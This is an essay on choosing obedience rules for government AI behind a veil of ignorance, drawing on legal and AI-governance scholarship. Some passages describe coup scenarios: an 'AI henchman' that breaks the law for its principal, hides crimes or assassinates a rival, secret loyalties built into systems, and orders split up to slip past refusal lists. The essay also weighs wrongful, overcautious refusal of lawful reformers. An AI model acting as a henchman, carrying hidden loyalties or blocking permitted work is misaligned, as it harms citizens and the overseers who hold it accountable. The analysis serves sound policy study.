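# Choosing how obedient government AI should be without knowing who will govern

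## Why the obedience of government AI is a design choice

Governments have begun to give AI systems some of officials' work, such as sorting applications, recalculating benefits and checking grants against policy. A state AI is an AI system that does government work under officials' orders. Somebody has to decide in advance which orders it will carry out and which it will refuse, delay or report, and that policy is its obedience rule. The rule matters most for orders from the officeholder, meaning the elected leader, or the leader's appointee, who commands the executive and its AI at a given time.

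One proposal is to decide how obedient government AI should be as if one did not know who will hold office. No single author has made the full argument. Its parts come from constitutional theory and from writing since 2025 about AI in government, much of it about the American presidency.

### One order, given twice

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Jack Goldsmith interviewed Alan Rozenshtein, a legal scholar at the University of Minnesota. Rozenshtein said that an agency could already run every asylum application through a scoring model, and that a president of either party could adjust the scores down or up. Suppose a new officeholder orders the asylum office to apply a much stricter standard to every pending case by Friday.

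In an office of human caseworkers, that order passes through many hands. A department lawyer may write back that the statute does not allow it. Supervisors can ask for clarification and wait for the answer. Caseworkers can read the new standard narrowly, or go on working through the files at their usual pace. Some may resign, and one may send the memo to a newspaper. (The same people can do all of this to an order that voters wanted and the law permits, which is a problem too.)

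Now suppose a state AI scores the files. An administrator changes a setting, and the system rescores the whole backlog overnight. No one else has to agree, and the system will refuse only if someone built it to.

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda for legal scholars, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) give three reasons why human subordinates sometimes resist a president: the law protects employees who refuse to break it, those who follow illegal orders may face criminal charges under a later president, and employees have moral and political commitments of their own. An AI system cannot lose a job or go to prison, and the three scholars see no reason to think it will face equivalent pressure by default. They expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers and agencies will optimise such systems for obedience to their principals, and ultimately to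 the president.

Leaks would also become rare. The public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because employees or officers spoke up, but engineers will build government AI to keep secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues add that officials who notice this may give their most controversial work to AI. A system that acts on thousands of files in a night may also finish before a court can issue an injunction, so the people it harmed could only sue afterwards.

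The forecast that government AI will be totally obedient is based on incentives, and nobody has measured it. Developers already train commercial models to refuse some requests, so the technology does not require total obedience. The forecast is better read as a claim about what buyers will ask for when no rule stops them.

### What held presidents back

The contrast between the two offices matters more if human friction provided much of the restraint. Rozenshtein argued that it did in his October 2025 lecture *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. American lawyers have long disputed the unitary executive theory, which holds that all executive power belongs to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. Rozenshtein thinks the dispute has been secondary in practice because one person cannot supervise 400 agencies and nearly three million employees, whatever the Constitution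 permits. Career officials can stall or misread a directive, and often they do not know what the president wants. He recalled Harry Truman's prediction that Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and find that nothing happened.

AI could loosen that limit. Rozenshtein estimates that a president can attend to perhaps 20 or 30 major issues and delegates the rest. He imagines training a model on the president's speeches, orders and posts, and requiring officials at every level to consult it before acting. White House staff would ask the president to correct a sample of the model's decisions, to keep it up to date as the president's views changed. The model would then predict the president's view for officials, even on issues the president had never considered, such as wetland permits and organic labels.

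Goldsmith was sceptical, and asked whether such a model would have done better than the defence secretary and the commander on the spot in deciding on a second strike against a suspected drug boat off Venezuela, given that the president's own preferences on the matter seemed unstable. Rozenshtein conceded the point for famous cases, where the people around the president can already guess what he wants. He expects the gain to come from the many small decisions that no political appointee watches, since his rough guess is that deciding individual cases makes up 99 percent of the executive's work by volume. The model only has to be a better agent than the existing chain of people. Goldsmith also doubted that the government has the competence to build any of this within three to five years, and Rozenshtein agreed that it would not manage the all-encompassing version.

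His distinction between practical and constitutional limits is somewhat too sharp, because some of what looks like friction is law taking effect through people. An employee can refuse an illegal order because a statute protects the refusal. If AI replaces the employee, the statute remains in force, but nobody is left to use it.

A more capable executive is not bad in itself. O'Keefe and colleagues grant that there are "significant benefits" in helping a president carry out his agenda, and they count democratic responsiveness among the possible gains from obedient systems. Goldsmith made the case more strongly. He argued that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy, and that presidents since Jefferson have tried to control it. He also asked why anyone should speak of dictatorship if the AI stays within the law. Rozenshtein replied that this argument depends mostly on the condition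 "within the law", which engineers do not yet know how to guarantee and Congress may never demand. He admitted that the remaining disagreement is about democracy itself. People should welcome a perfectly obedient executive if they think the president alone expresses the popular will, but not if they think that will lies in the balance between president, Congress and civil service.

### The four levels

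People set the obedience of a state AI in its training, its operating instructions, the contract for it and the law that governs it.

Developers first shape a model's behaviour in training, where they reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. This is how a model learns to refuse certain requests. Some scholars want models to refuse illegal acts in general, a proposal they call law-following AI. Training can also make a model more obedient, as it would in Rozenshtein's model of the president's preferences. A company usually makes these choices, but an agency with a copy of an openly released model can retrain it without asking anyone.

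Operating instructions are the standing text and settings that an agency gives to a finished system, such as the cut-off score in the asylum example. Some existing instructions follow a president's programme. One agency in the Department of Health and Human Services reported two tools that flag grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's executive orders against diversity programmes, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A successor with the opposite policy could probably keep the same tools and have them check for conflicts with new orders.

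A contract can let the vendor forbid some uses and the government insist on others. Such contracts cover much of the AI that agencies run. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors were involved in 72 percent of the fully deployed uses for which agencies reported who did the development. But a vendor's terms constrain the government only if it needs that vendor. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the administration told federal agencies to drop the company. Developers have even less control over models they release openly. In Rozenshtein's example, Meta had no way to refuse when the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that the administration set up in 2025, used the company's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email.

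Law can bind everyone at the other levels, at least in theory. Congress could require its own approval before the executive deploys a highly capable system, or attach conditions to the money that buys one. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the open question of whether engineers could build government AI that automatically complies with court orders, answers congressional subpoenas or reports abuses to Congress. Rozenshtein notes that a president can veto such a statute, and that the executive, which has to apply it, can read it narrowly.

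Rules that the executive writes for itself are easier to pass and undo. The Biden administration required extra safeguards for AI that affected people's rights or safety. The Trump administration replaced those categories with a single "high-impact" one, which covers uses where the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found that most flagged uses stayed flagged, but agencies downgraded 32, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement.

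If legislators and contract negotiators don't decide how obedient a government AI should be, the choice falls to whoever writes its settings, and those people generally work for the officeholder. A government can therefore end up with a fully obedient AI even though nobody ever decided that it should have one.

### How much of the work AI does now

The broadest public measure of government AI use in the United States is an inventory kept by the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The 2025 edition, last updated on 14 April 2026, has 3,611 entries from 56 agencies, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that about half of them, 1,818, were deployed or on trial.

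The growth rate is less certain than the total. Government Executive put the increase from 2024 at 105 percent and Brookings put it at 69 percent, because they used different counts for 2024. Some of the increase also reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this came from fuller reporting, with no major change in use.

Most entries, unlike the asylum order, involve summarising text, finding patterns in data or running chatbots. Agencies class 445 as high-impact, nearly half of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs. That class is loosely defined, because an official can say that a score only informed a human decision, and outsiders often cannot tell whether that is true.

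Command matters most in the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and national security uses elsewhere, and the count leaves all of these out. The inventory therefore does not cover the Defense Logistics Agency, the military's supply arm. Konkel (2026) reported in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency* that nearly 200 AI agents were already running autonomously there in September 2026. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets civilian agencies certify many uses of common commercial software as a group instead of listing each one, unless the use is high-impact.

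Civilian agencies may also be losing human checks. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reports that in October an IT official at the Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. This is the view of one official in one department, but it suggests that staff shortages could remove the person who might have objected, without anyone intending to make the system more obedient.

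Canada is moving the same way on a smaller scale. Its first public register covers over 400 systems in 42 institutions, from early experiments to working tools, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, describes uses such as clearing backlogs of recalculated unemployment claims and speeding up routine, low-risk applications for passports and temporary work permits.

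These figures measure how widely governments use AI, not how much authority any system has or how it would respond to an improper order. O'Keefe and colleagues think AI has yet to transform the executive branch, and they want the rules in place before it does.

### Two errors and one rule

Two kinds of officeholder could issue the asylum order. A legitimate reformer seeks large and perhaps unwelcome changes within their constitutional powers, and might issue the order because voters backed a stricter policy and the statute allows one. A would-be autocrat tries to use the state to escape elections, courts or the legislature, and might issue the order in the same words, setting the Friday deadline so that the work is finished before a judge can stop it.

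| Who gives the order | The state AI obeys | The state AI refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be autocrat, seeking to escape a constitutional check | **Wrongful obedience:** the order helps the officeholder break the constitutional order | The check holds |
| Legitimate reformer, acting within the office's powers | The policy takes effect | **Wrongful refusal:** the system blocks an order that the officeholder was entitled to give |

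The top row covers only some of a would-be autocrat's orders. Such a leader also orders the state to pay pensions and repair roads, and carrying out those orders is not an error. The difficulty comes when the system cannot tell legitimate orders from wrongful ones. Making it more likely to refuse then prevents some wrongful obedience but causes more wrongful refusal, and making it more compliant does the reverse.

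Anyone who knows which party is about to take office will be tempted to worry about only one of the two errors. In a conversation with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein suggested guarding against this by asking how you would feel if "the other guy" had the same power.

Philosophers and economists have a stricter version of that test, called the veil of ignorance, which owes most to John Rawls and John Harsanyi. Behind the veil, you choose a rule without knowing the facts that would let you favour yourself. Here the chooser does not know who will hold office, and so has to pick one obedience rule for both the would-be autocrat and the legitimate reformer.

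## What the chooser may know and what is hidden

The case for choosing a single rule for both kinds of officeholder has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A state AI and its obedience rule will outlast the officeholder who installed them.
2. Whoever chooses the rule cannot know who will command the system over its lifetime.
3. A rule that is safe only under a leader the chooser trusts will also serve a leader the chooser distrusts.
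4. The chooser should therefore pick a rule that would be acceptable under either leader.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that the rule lasts. If each new officeholder got a new system and a new rule, the chooser would know who the rule was for and could fit it to that person. But when a rule stays in force after an election, nobody can be sure who will use it, and a system that takes orders from whoever holds the office will obey trusted and distrusted leaders alike.

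Systems tend to last, because an agency that has replaced its caseworkers cannot quickly rehire them. Rules are less durable, as the fate of the Biden administration's safeguards showed. The premise is therefore fully true only where training, a contract or a statute makes the rule hard to change. Elsewhere it is only partly true. A would-be autocrat who inherits a system with limits can remove them, but this takes time and may attract attention, whereas a fully obedient system needs no changes.

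In *Liberty by Design* (2025), the programmer Jordan Fisher imagines a president in 2030, hated by every party, who orders the AI that runs the FBI to build a case against his opponents. It refuses, because Congress has required government AI to abide by the Constitution. He then claims that a rival is a terrorist working with an enemy, and the system opens an investigation. When that plot runs into trouble, he tries to replace the system with one that will take any order. Congress has to approve the replacement, and a group of citizens who test it find its hidden flaw. The story shows how a limit can force an abuser into steps that other people can see, and how a disguised order can get past the limit. Because it is fiction, it is not evidence of how such systems would behave.

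Fisher writes that "we should assume that one day we'll elect a would-be tyrant," and he wants a government in which democracy would survive that. In the longer web version of *Liberty by Design*, he supposes that engineers have already made AI safe and loyal to its users, so the remaining danger comes from the users.

His assumption is less pessimistic than it sounds when applied over a long period. If the chance of electing such a leader is *p* in each term, and the terms are independent, the chance of electing at least one in *n* terms is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance would be 23 percent over five terms and 40 percent over ten. The case for planning for a bad commander therefore grows stronger the longer a system stays in use.

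But a chooser who plans only for the tyrant will make the system refuse too much, which will hinder legitimate reformers. Fisher wants the government to automate, provided that oversight grows with automation. The veil of ignorance requires more than he advises, because the chooser must plan for both the tyrant and the reformer at once.

### Three versions of the veil

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles of justice before they know their own place in society, a situation he called the original position. The parties do not know their class, their talents or even what they value in life, so none of them can tailor the principles to their own advantage. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and politics.

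That veil hides too much for choosing an obedience rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, the parties know nothing of their own society's history or wealth, so they could not know whether it has working courts. But Rawls lifted the veil in four stages. Once the parties have agreed on principles of justice, they become delegates to a constitutional convention. They still know nothing about themselves or other individuals, but they learn general facts about their society, including its resources, level of economic development and political culture. They use these facts to look for the just constitution most likely to produce just and effective laws. In the third stage they make laws and policies. In the fourth they apply the rules with all the available information, according to the Seven Pillars Institute's *Justice as Fairness*.

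An obedience rule fits best at the convention, because the rule settles what an officeholder can do with the powers of the office. Only the choice of the rule then happens behind the veil, so an official, judge or AI system that later applies the rule to an order may look at who gave it and why. Rawls thought that any workable political procedure can produce unjust laws, and that delegates to the convention should look for one that is less likely to.

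The economist John Harsanyi hid much less from his chooser, who knows everything about people's desires and circumstances except which person he is. The chooser assumes he is equally likely to be anyone, so he picks the rule with the highest average well-being. *Rational choice and the original position* (Gaus and Thrasher, 2015) contrasts this equal-chance assumption with the maximin rule, which favours the option with the least bad worst outcome and which Rawls relied on for part of his career.

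Applied to a state AI, Harsanyi's method gives each rule *r* a value:

V(*r*) = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ [ *p* · uᵢ(*r*, autocrat) + (1 − *p*) · uᵢ(*r*, reformer) ]

Here *n* is the number of people, uᵢ is how well person *i* fares, and *p* is now the probability that the officeholder is a would-be autocrat. For simplicity, the formula leaves out officeholders who are neither would-be autocrats nor reformers. Harsanyi's method gives the chooser an equal chance of being each person, so each person has a weight of 1/*n*. It gives no reason to treat an autocrat and a reformer as equally likely, so *p* has to come from evidence.

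Rawls and Harsanyi both ask people to imagine ignorance. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), argues that constitution-makers are often ignorant in fact. People who set rules for a long series of decisions cannot tell whether they will win or lose each one. Self-interest then leads them to choose rules that work well for the average participant, much as players can agree on the rules of a game before they see their cards. The book's foreword calls this ignorance "generational uncertainty". *The Reason of Rules* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) later developed a method for studying rules on the same foundations.

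Rawls warned readers not to confuse Buchanan and Tullock's account with his own constitutional convention, which is part of a moral theory. Buchanan and Tullock expect people to choose fair rules only when they really are uncertain how the rules will affect them. Rawls's delegates show how people ought to reason, even people who have seen the polls and know who is likely to win.

They also listed what it would take for a self-interested person to back a partisan rule. That person must foresee the issues that will come up, foresee losing on some of them under the generally best rule, and know of another rule that would do better. The gain must be larger than the person's losses under the partisan rule on all other issues. Everyone else must also agree to the partisan rule.

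An administration that writes the settings of its own AI can meet most of these conditions. It knows its programme, it knows that an obedient system would carry it out faster, and it needs nobody's agreement. The main remaining restraint is the worry that its opponents could later control the same system, and a government focused on the next two years may ignore that.

Buchanan and Tullock admitted that their reasoning fails where one group expects to stay dominant, because such a group gains nothing from sharing power. Real uncertainty is therefore weakest for the very person it should restrain, since a would-be autocrat does not plan to lose the next election. Imagined ignorance avoids this problem, but only if people agree to imagine it. (The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's "veil rules" are meant to make actual lawmakers uncertain about whom their decisions will benefit.)

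Their chapter also contains a simple model of the choice, in which each person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are the harm that other people's collective decisions may do to that person, and they fall as more people have to agree to a decision. Decision-making costs rise as more people have to agree, and rise steeply near unanimity because anyone can hold out for a better deal. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

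If a state AI is fully obedient, only one person has to agree to a decision. Anyone who expects to be that person foresees no external costs, so it matters a lot whether the chooser knows who will govern. Extra approvals and refusals reduce external costs, but they also add delay and prevent some reforms. Buchanan and Tullock thought people would want wider agreement for decisions that can take away someone's rights or property than for decisions about ordinary public services. An obedience rule could likewise limit orders to cancel residence permits more tightly than orders to reschedule appointments.

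### Building the veil for a state AI

Choosing an obedience rule calls for something close to Rawls's convention, with Harsanyi's use of probabilities added.

| Fact | Does the chooser know it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The officeholder's name and party | No | The chooser would worry about only one of the two errors |
| The officeholder's programme | No | The chooser would judge each refusal by whether they liked the policy |
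| The chooser's own party, job and social position | No | The chooser could write the rule to suit themselves |
| How often elected leaders try to escape constitutional checks | Yes | Without it, the chooser cannot weigh the two errors |
| The strength of the courts and the legislature | Yes | A rule can leave an abuse to the courts only if they can act in time |
| The system's abilities and typical mistakes | Yes | A rule against illegal orders fails if the system cannot recognise them |

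Some facts are hard to classify as known or hidden. The chooser may know the rate of abuse among elected leaders in general, but not the rate for one party's leaders, because that would let party influence the choice. Polls for the next election stay hidden for the same reason. Rawls required that principles of justice contain no proper names and no descriptions rigged to pick out particular people, and the same test works here. A rule that tightens its limits under "any president who won less than half the popular vote" could fail this test without naming anyone, because the description may fit only one candidate in a given year.

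Courts can look strong merely because the current officeholder obeys them, so the chooser needs to know how they have coped with hostile leaders as well as how they are working this year.

In the asylum case, the chooser would know that the system can finish rescoring before a judge hears a challenge, but not who ordered the rescoring or whether the new standard was stricter or more lenient. Knowing the timing is enough to consider whether any mass rescoring should wait a few days. People who want a delay only when the standard gets stricter are relying on a fact the veil was supposed to hide.

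### The official, the minority and the reformer's voters

Someone behind the veil might turn out to be an official in the asylum office. A system that refuses illegal orders would spare officials the risk of prosecution under a later president. Officials also have a less admirable reason to like refusals, since every order sent back for human review preserves some of their influence. An obedience rule designed only from the official's position would probably be too restrictive.

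Citizens in an unpopular minority have more to fear from wrongful obedience. If a would-be autocrat uses the system to cancel residence permits or open investigations, they are likely to be among the first targets, and a court ruling two years later may come too late to help them. But they can also lose from wrongful refusal. If the existing scoring model is biased against them and a reformer orders the agency to stop using it, a system that resists sudden policy changes would prolong the injustice.

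The obvious danger for people who voted for the reformer is that they win the election and nothing changes. If the AI refuses the reformer's orders, their votes lose some of their value, and they may reasonably object that nobody elected the engineers. But most voters can expect to lose an election at some point, and the system will then take orders from someone they voted against.

The chooser has to consider all of these people, because imagining just one would replace one bias with another. The choice between Rawls and Harsanyi matters here. Suppose a more obedient system would make 95 of every 100 people better off by one unit each and the other five worse off by ten units each. The average gain is 0.45 units per person, so Harsanyi's chooser would accept the system. If the five lose basic rights, Rawls's parties would refuse it, because he thought nobody would accept a lasting loss of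 their own rights so that others could gain more in total.

The chooser might also turn out to be the would-be autocrat. Harsanyi's method counts that person's pleasure in power but gives it only a tiny weight in a country of millions. Rawls would give it none, since he held that principles of justice determine which desires should count.

### When the leader's intentions are known

Suppose the leading candidate has publicly promised to ignore any court that rules against him. Choosing a rule as if nobody had heard the promise may seem negligent. Rawls faced a general form of this complaint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes critics who think his parties know too little about their own purposes to choose rationally, and utilitarians who think justice depends on the facts about people's desires that he hides from the parties. Harsanyi's chooser would know about the promise,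 because the only thing he doesn't know is who he is.

One reply is that people can use the evidence in other ways. Voters can reject the candidate, the legislature can refuse to fund the system, and a judge can take the promise into account when one of his orders comes to court. A good general rule may also cover the danger already. If the system refuses to help anyone defy a final court order, it will refuse to help this candidate do so, whatever he has said. Knowing his intentions would help most with abuses that look lawful, such as the terrorism claim in Fisher's story.

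Rawls hid particular facts because he thought people who knew the desires and institutions of their own society would build its existing injustices into their principles. A rule written in alarm about one candidate would similarly build one year's quarrel into a system that may run for decades. The other party is usually just as sure about its opponent's intentions, and if both parties write rules on that basis, each will undo the other's rules whenever it takes power.

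These replies are good ones for rules that are hard to change. They are much weaker for decisions that don't outlast the leader, such as a one-year contract or whether to switch a system on next month, because the main reason for ignoring the leader's identity no longer applies. A legislature with strong evidence against the current leader could withhold a system for one term and still write the permanent rule without regard to who is in office. However, the legislature might present ordinary partisanship as a temporary precaution.

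### Whether "autocrat" and "reformer" are neutral terms

The labels "reformer" and "would-be autocrat" may be partisan, since the parties often disagree about which one fits a given leader. Suppose a president dismisses the heads of agencies that Congress made independent. Supporters of the unitary executive theory think the Constitution gives him that power. Their opponents think he is escaping a check that Congress was entitled to create. A chooser who does not know the president's party still has to decide which side is right about the law.

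The obedience rule can list acts, such as helping to cancel an election, without labeling anyone. The chooser can check each entry by imagining the same order from a leader of the other party. The chooser must accept that both kinds of leader will sometimes hold office, but people who disagree about every recent president can still agree on that.

This removes much of the bias, but it cannot remove honest disagreement. Rawls used "burdens of judgment" to mean the limits of knowledge and differences in experience that lead even reasonable, impartial people to different conclusions. He hid the parties' religious and philosophical convictions from them, but the chooser's views about the Constitution cannot all be hidden in the same way, because a chooser with no view of what it allows could not tell wrongful obedience from proper obedience.

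It makes more sense for the chooser to know the competing theories but not which one the courts will adopt. Such a chooser would look for a rule that is tolerable under each theory. That rule is fairly easy to find for orders to cancel an election or jail legislators without charge, since neither theory permits them. But if the order is to dismiss the head of an independent agency, somebody has to settle what the law is before it is clear whether the system should obey.

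## The obedience rules to choose from

A court case about whether a president may dismiss the head of an independent agency can take years, and a state AI that handles personnel orders has to decide whether to process the dismissal before the court rules. Obedience rules differ most in cases like this. The system could obey the officeholder, obey any order the executive's own lawyers call lawful, follow an independent reading of the law, obey every order except those on a short refusal list, or refuse any order it judges to be morally wrong.

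Five orders help to compare these rules. Suppose that an AI system does the work on which each order depends.

1. End a grant programme, as the officeholder promised voters, in a way the statute allows.
2. Dismiss officials whom a statute protects. The officeholder's lawyers argue that the statute is unconstitutional, and the courts have not settled the question.
3. Withhold money that the legislature voted for a purpose the officeholder dislikes. The lawyers argue that the budget law sets a maximum and obliges nobody to spend it.
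4. Choose targets for tax audits from a list of people who gave money to the officeholder's opponents.
5. Stop the certification of an election that the officeholder lost.

### Obeying the officeholder

The simplest rule is that the system carries out any order from the person in charge. The best argument for it is Goldsmith's point that voters elect the president and not the bureaucracy, though he was asking about AI that stays within the law. Critics of total obedience have given the most detailed account of it.

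*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls a system that obeys in this way an "AI henchman". A henchman is loyal to its principal, the person it works for, and breaks the law whenever that serves the principal's interests. It would still obey most laws most of the time, because getting caught could hurt the principal. The article compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. (O'Keefe and a co-author, Christoph Winter, later wrote the research agenda on executive-branch AI with Rozenshtein.)

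An AI henchman could be a better accomplice than a human. It would have no reason to testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its operators might be able to erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from the principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. These predictions are about future systems that can do any computer task as well as a human expert.

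Fear of punishment would restrain a henchman only as far as its principal risked punishment. In one of the article's scenarios, set in 2032, a president in a hard re-election campaign secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The order is illegal even if the courts would hold her immune from prosecution, but that immunity would give a henchman much less reason to refuse.

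### Obeying the executive's lawyers

Legal advice already limits what human officials do. O'Keefe and colleagues explain that the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. Presidents usually delegate this to the attorney general, who delegates it to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. A state AI could check doubtful orders against the office's opinions and refuse those that its lawyers had not approved. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" has much the same effect if the agency's own lawyers decide what is lawful.

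This rule has advantages. Disputes over many legal limits on the executive are unlikely to come before a court, so a government lawyer's opinion may be the only one available. A lawyer also has to sign that opinion. Some lawyers will refuse to defend a bad argument, and the next administration can read what the others wrote.

The weakness is that the officeholder chooses the lawyers. If one won't sign, the officeholder can look for another who will. With no caseworkers left to persuade, one doubtful legal opinion could change how every government AI system behaves in one afternoon.

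Congress may have trouble imposing anything stricter, because requiring the executive to use AI that sometimes refuses to follow the president's interpretation of the law might intrude on the president's own powers. O'Keefe and colleagues leave that question open.

### Following the law on an independent reading

The main alternative is law-following AI, which O'Keefe and colleagues propose. A law-following system is loyal to its principal but refuses to break the law, even if the principal wants it to and whether or not anyone would be punished. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. An agency would have to show that a system follows the law before using it for the most sensitive government work.

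The article does not rely on lawsuits after harm occurs, and its prison example shows why. Suppose a warden forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay. If an AI system running the prison does the same thing, the prisoner cannot sue the system, because the statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff are not liable either, because the system deceived them. If the state is immune from suit under its own law, the prisoner gets nothing.

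O'Keefe and colleagues want AI to work from ordinary legal texts rather than have engineers translate statutes into code. Current models can reason about such texts "with some reliability", and they expect later models to find the relevant law, notice when it changes and consult human lawyers in hard cases. They prefer this approach to keeping AI out of government, which would give up better public services and might leave officials unable to supervise private AI.

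The authors have not settled which laws should bind the system. They think the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence) matter much more than minor regulations, and that requiring obedience to every law may be too burdensome. Many laws also depend on what someone intended or knew, and lawyers would need a way to apply such tests to software.

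**How the system judges legality.** The system could reason from the legal texts to its own conclusion, but it might reach a very unorthodox one and act on it across a whole government. The paper favors having the system predict how a court would rule, since people already accept courts as the authority on disputed law. The prediction has to exclude improper influences, so the system must not conclude that an act is lawful because a judge would take a bribe, nobody would find the evidence, or the president would issue a pardon. American federal judges make a similar prediction when state law is unclear and they have to estimate how the state's highest court would rule. Prediction works badly for the many limits on the executive that no court is likely to consider.

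**How sure the system must be.** Almost any large reform carries some legal risk, so a system that refused every order that might be illegal would block much of ordinary government. The earlier web version of *Law-Following AI* said that these systems should be allowed to run some legal risk. The published article is more cautious and expresses only openness to the idea. One way to make the choice explicit is to set a threshold *t* and have the system refuse any order it considers more likely than *t* to be illegal. Raising *t* reduces wrongful refusals but increases wrongful obedience.

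Independence also creates a new centre of power. If one district judge could change the interpretation of the law that all the systems follow, people would put great pressure on that judge, and any mistake would spread to every system. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country.

The most serious gap is technical, because developers cannot yet guarantee that a system will stay within any set of limits, legal or otherwise. According to the article, current training methods often fail. Law-following AI is therefore a design goal that still needs research, and agencies cannot yet buy it as a finished product.

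### How much harm the law allows

A system that understood the law perfectly could still do a lot of damage. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that law-following systems would not always act morally, since many immoral acts are legal, often for good reasons.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how this could help someone seize power. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would remove that limit, so a leader could enforce neglected rules against opponents and leave supporters alone. An agency might inspect every restaurant owned by a critic, find a real violation in each and close them all, and each closure could be legal on its own. Even if the law forbids selective enforcement, an AI system that is given one file at a time may not detect the pattern.

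A leader could also use AI to search for loopholes in the limits on their power, or to write legal justifications that a law-following system would accept. Some acts that could help a coup may not be illegal. Forethought gives the example of building secret loyalties into an AI system, so that it appears to serve an institution but actually serves one person. Forethought wants separate bans on such acts.

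A would-be autocrat with a friendly legislature can change the law. An AI system that follows the law may then have to carry out orders it would previously have refused.

This is a strong objection to relying on legality alone, but it doesn't show that the system should refuse every lawful order that looks dangerous. A legitimate reformer may also want to use neglected powers, for example to enforce a pollution law that the last three governments ignored. Critics will call this an abuse, and a system that refused aggressive but lawful enforcement would often act as those critics wanted.

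### Refusing only named acts

Under a short refusal list, the system obeys unless ordered to do something on the list, such as helping to stop the certification of an election, jailing legislators without charge or defying a final court order. The system does not need a view on every legal question, and the officeholder keeps control of ordinary policy.

Forethought asks for more than this. It wants government AI to follow the law and serve no partisan interest. Where possible, it wants the systems to follow only orders that fit the official purpose of their institution. They should also refuse to help anyone get around security measures or create secret loyalties. For the armed forces, Forethought recommends that no one person command enough AI systems to stage a coup. It suggests more tentatively that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens at home.

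Some of these limits would fit on a short list more easily than others. Engineers can test whether a system will help someone disable security logs. A ban on serving partisan interests is much harder to apply, because almost any popular policy helps the party that carries it out. For example, ending the grant programme might please the officeholder's voters, but they voted for that policy.

Forethought is unsure which rules would work best, and warns that overcautious ones could greatly reduce productivity and give a power-seeking leader an easy excuse to remove them. This is a good reason to keep the list short. Forethought also uses the veil of ignorance to argue that even powerful leaders have reason to support protections when nobody knows who will be in a position to seize power. Like Buchanan and Tullock's argument, this one is weakest for leaders who expect to stay in power.

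A system that refuses only a short list of acts may still help with harmful acts the list omits. An officeholder can also split a forbidden act into requests that look harmless. Instead of ordering the system to stop certification, the officeholder might ask it to recheck signatures in six counties, then change a delivery schedule, then create a new form for local officials to complete. Forethought acknowledges that some misuse looks like ordinary politics and may become visible only over many sessions. The system therefore needs some way to detect when separate orders add up to a forbidden act.

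Every rule also needs interpretation. Forethought considers three methods for unclear cases and finds dangers in all of them. If the system follows what the rule's writers privately intended, they gain too much power. If it defers completely to a committee or a court, that body could stage its own coup. If it relies on its own reading of the text, it may act on an unforeseen loophole. Forethought's firmest advice is to test both the rule and the system on an enormous number of strange cases before anyone depends on them.

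### Refusing on moral judgment

Another rule would let a system refuse anything it judged seriously wrong. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, comes close to this rule on questions of power. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review essay, it tells Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways". The constitution compares such a refusal to a soldier's refusal to fire on peaceful protesters, and applies the instruction even to requests from Anthropic.

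The instruction names one kind of harm, as an entry on a short refusal list would. But during a conversation, the model has to decide what counts as "illegitimate". Two people who both oppose tyranny could disagree about whether dismissing protected officials concentrates power illegitimately or returns it to the elected president.

OpenAI's published position puts more emphasis on who has access to AI. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes a future in which the benefits or control of AI are "concentrated in the hands of a few". This supports spreading the technology widely but doesn't specify how a model should respond to an officeholder's order. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how its models should behave, lists preventing serious harm to users and others among its aims.

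These documents may not protect anyone from a government's own version of a model. The Model Spec covers the models behind OpenAI's products, including those that developers use through its API. The quoted part of Anthropic's instruction makes no exception for heads of government, but the instruction can affect only models that Anthropic trains to follow it. A company can train a separate model for a defence ministry to behave differently. Anyone who wants the published limits to apply to that model would need to put them in the contract or in law, then check that the model the ministry receives follows them.

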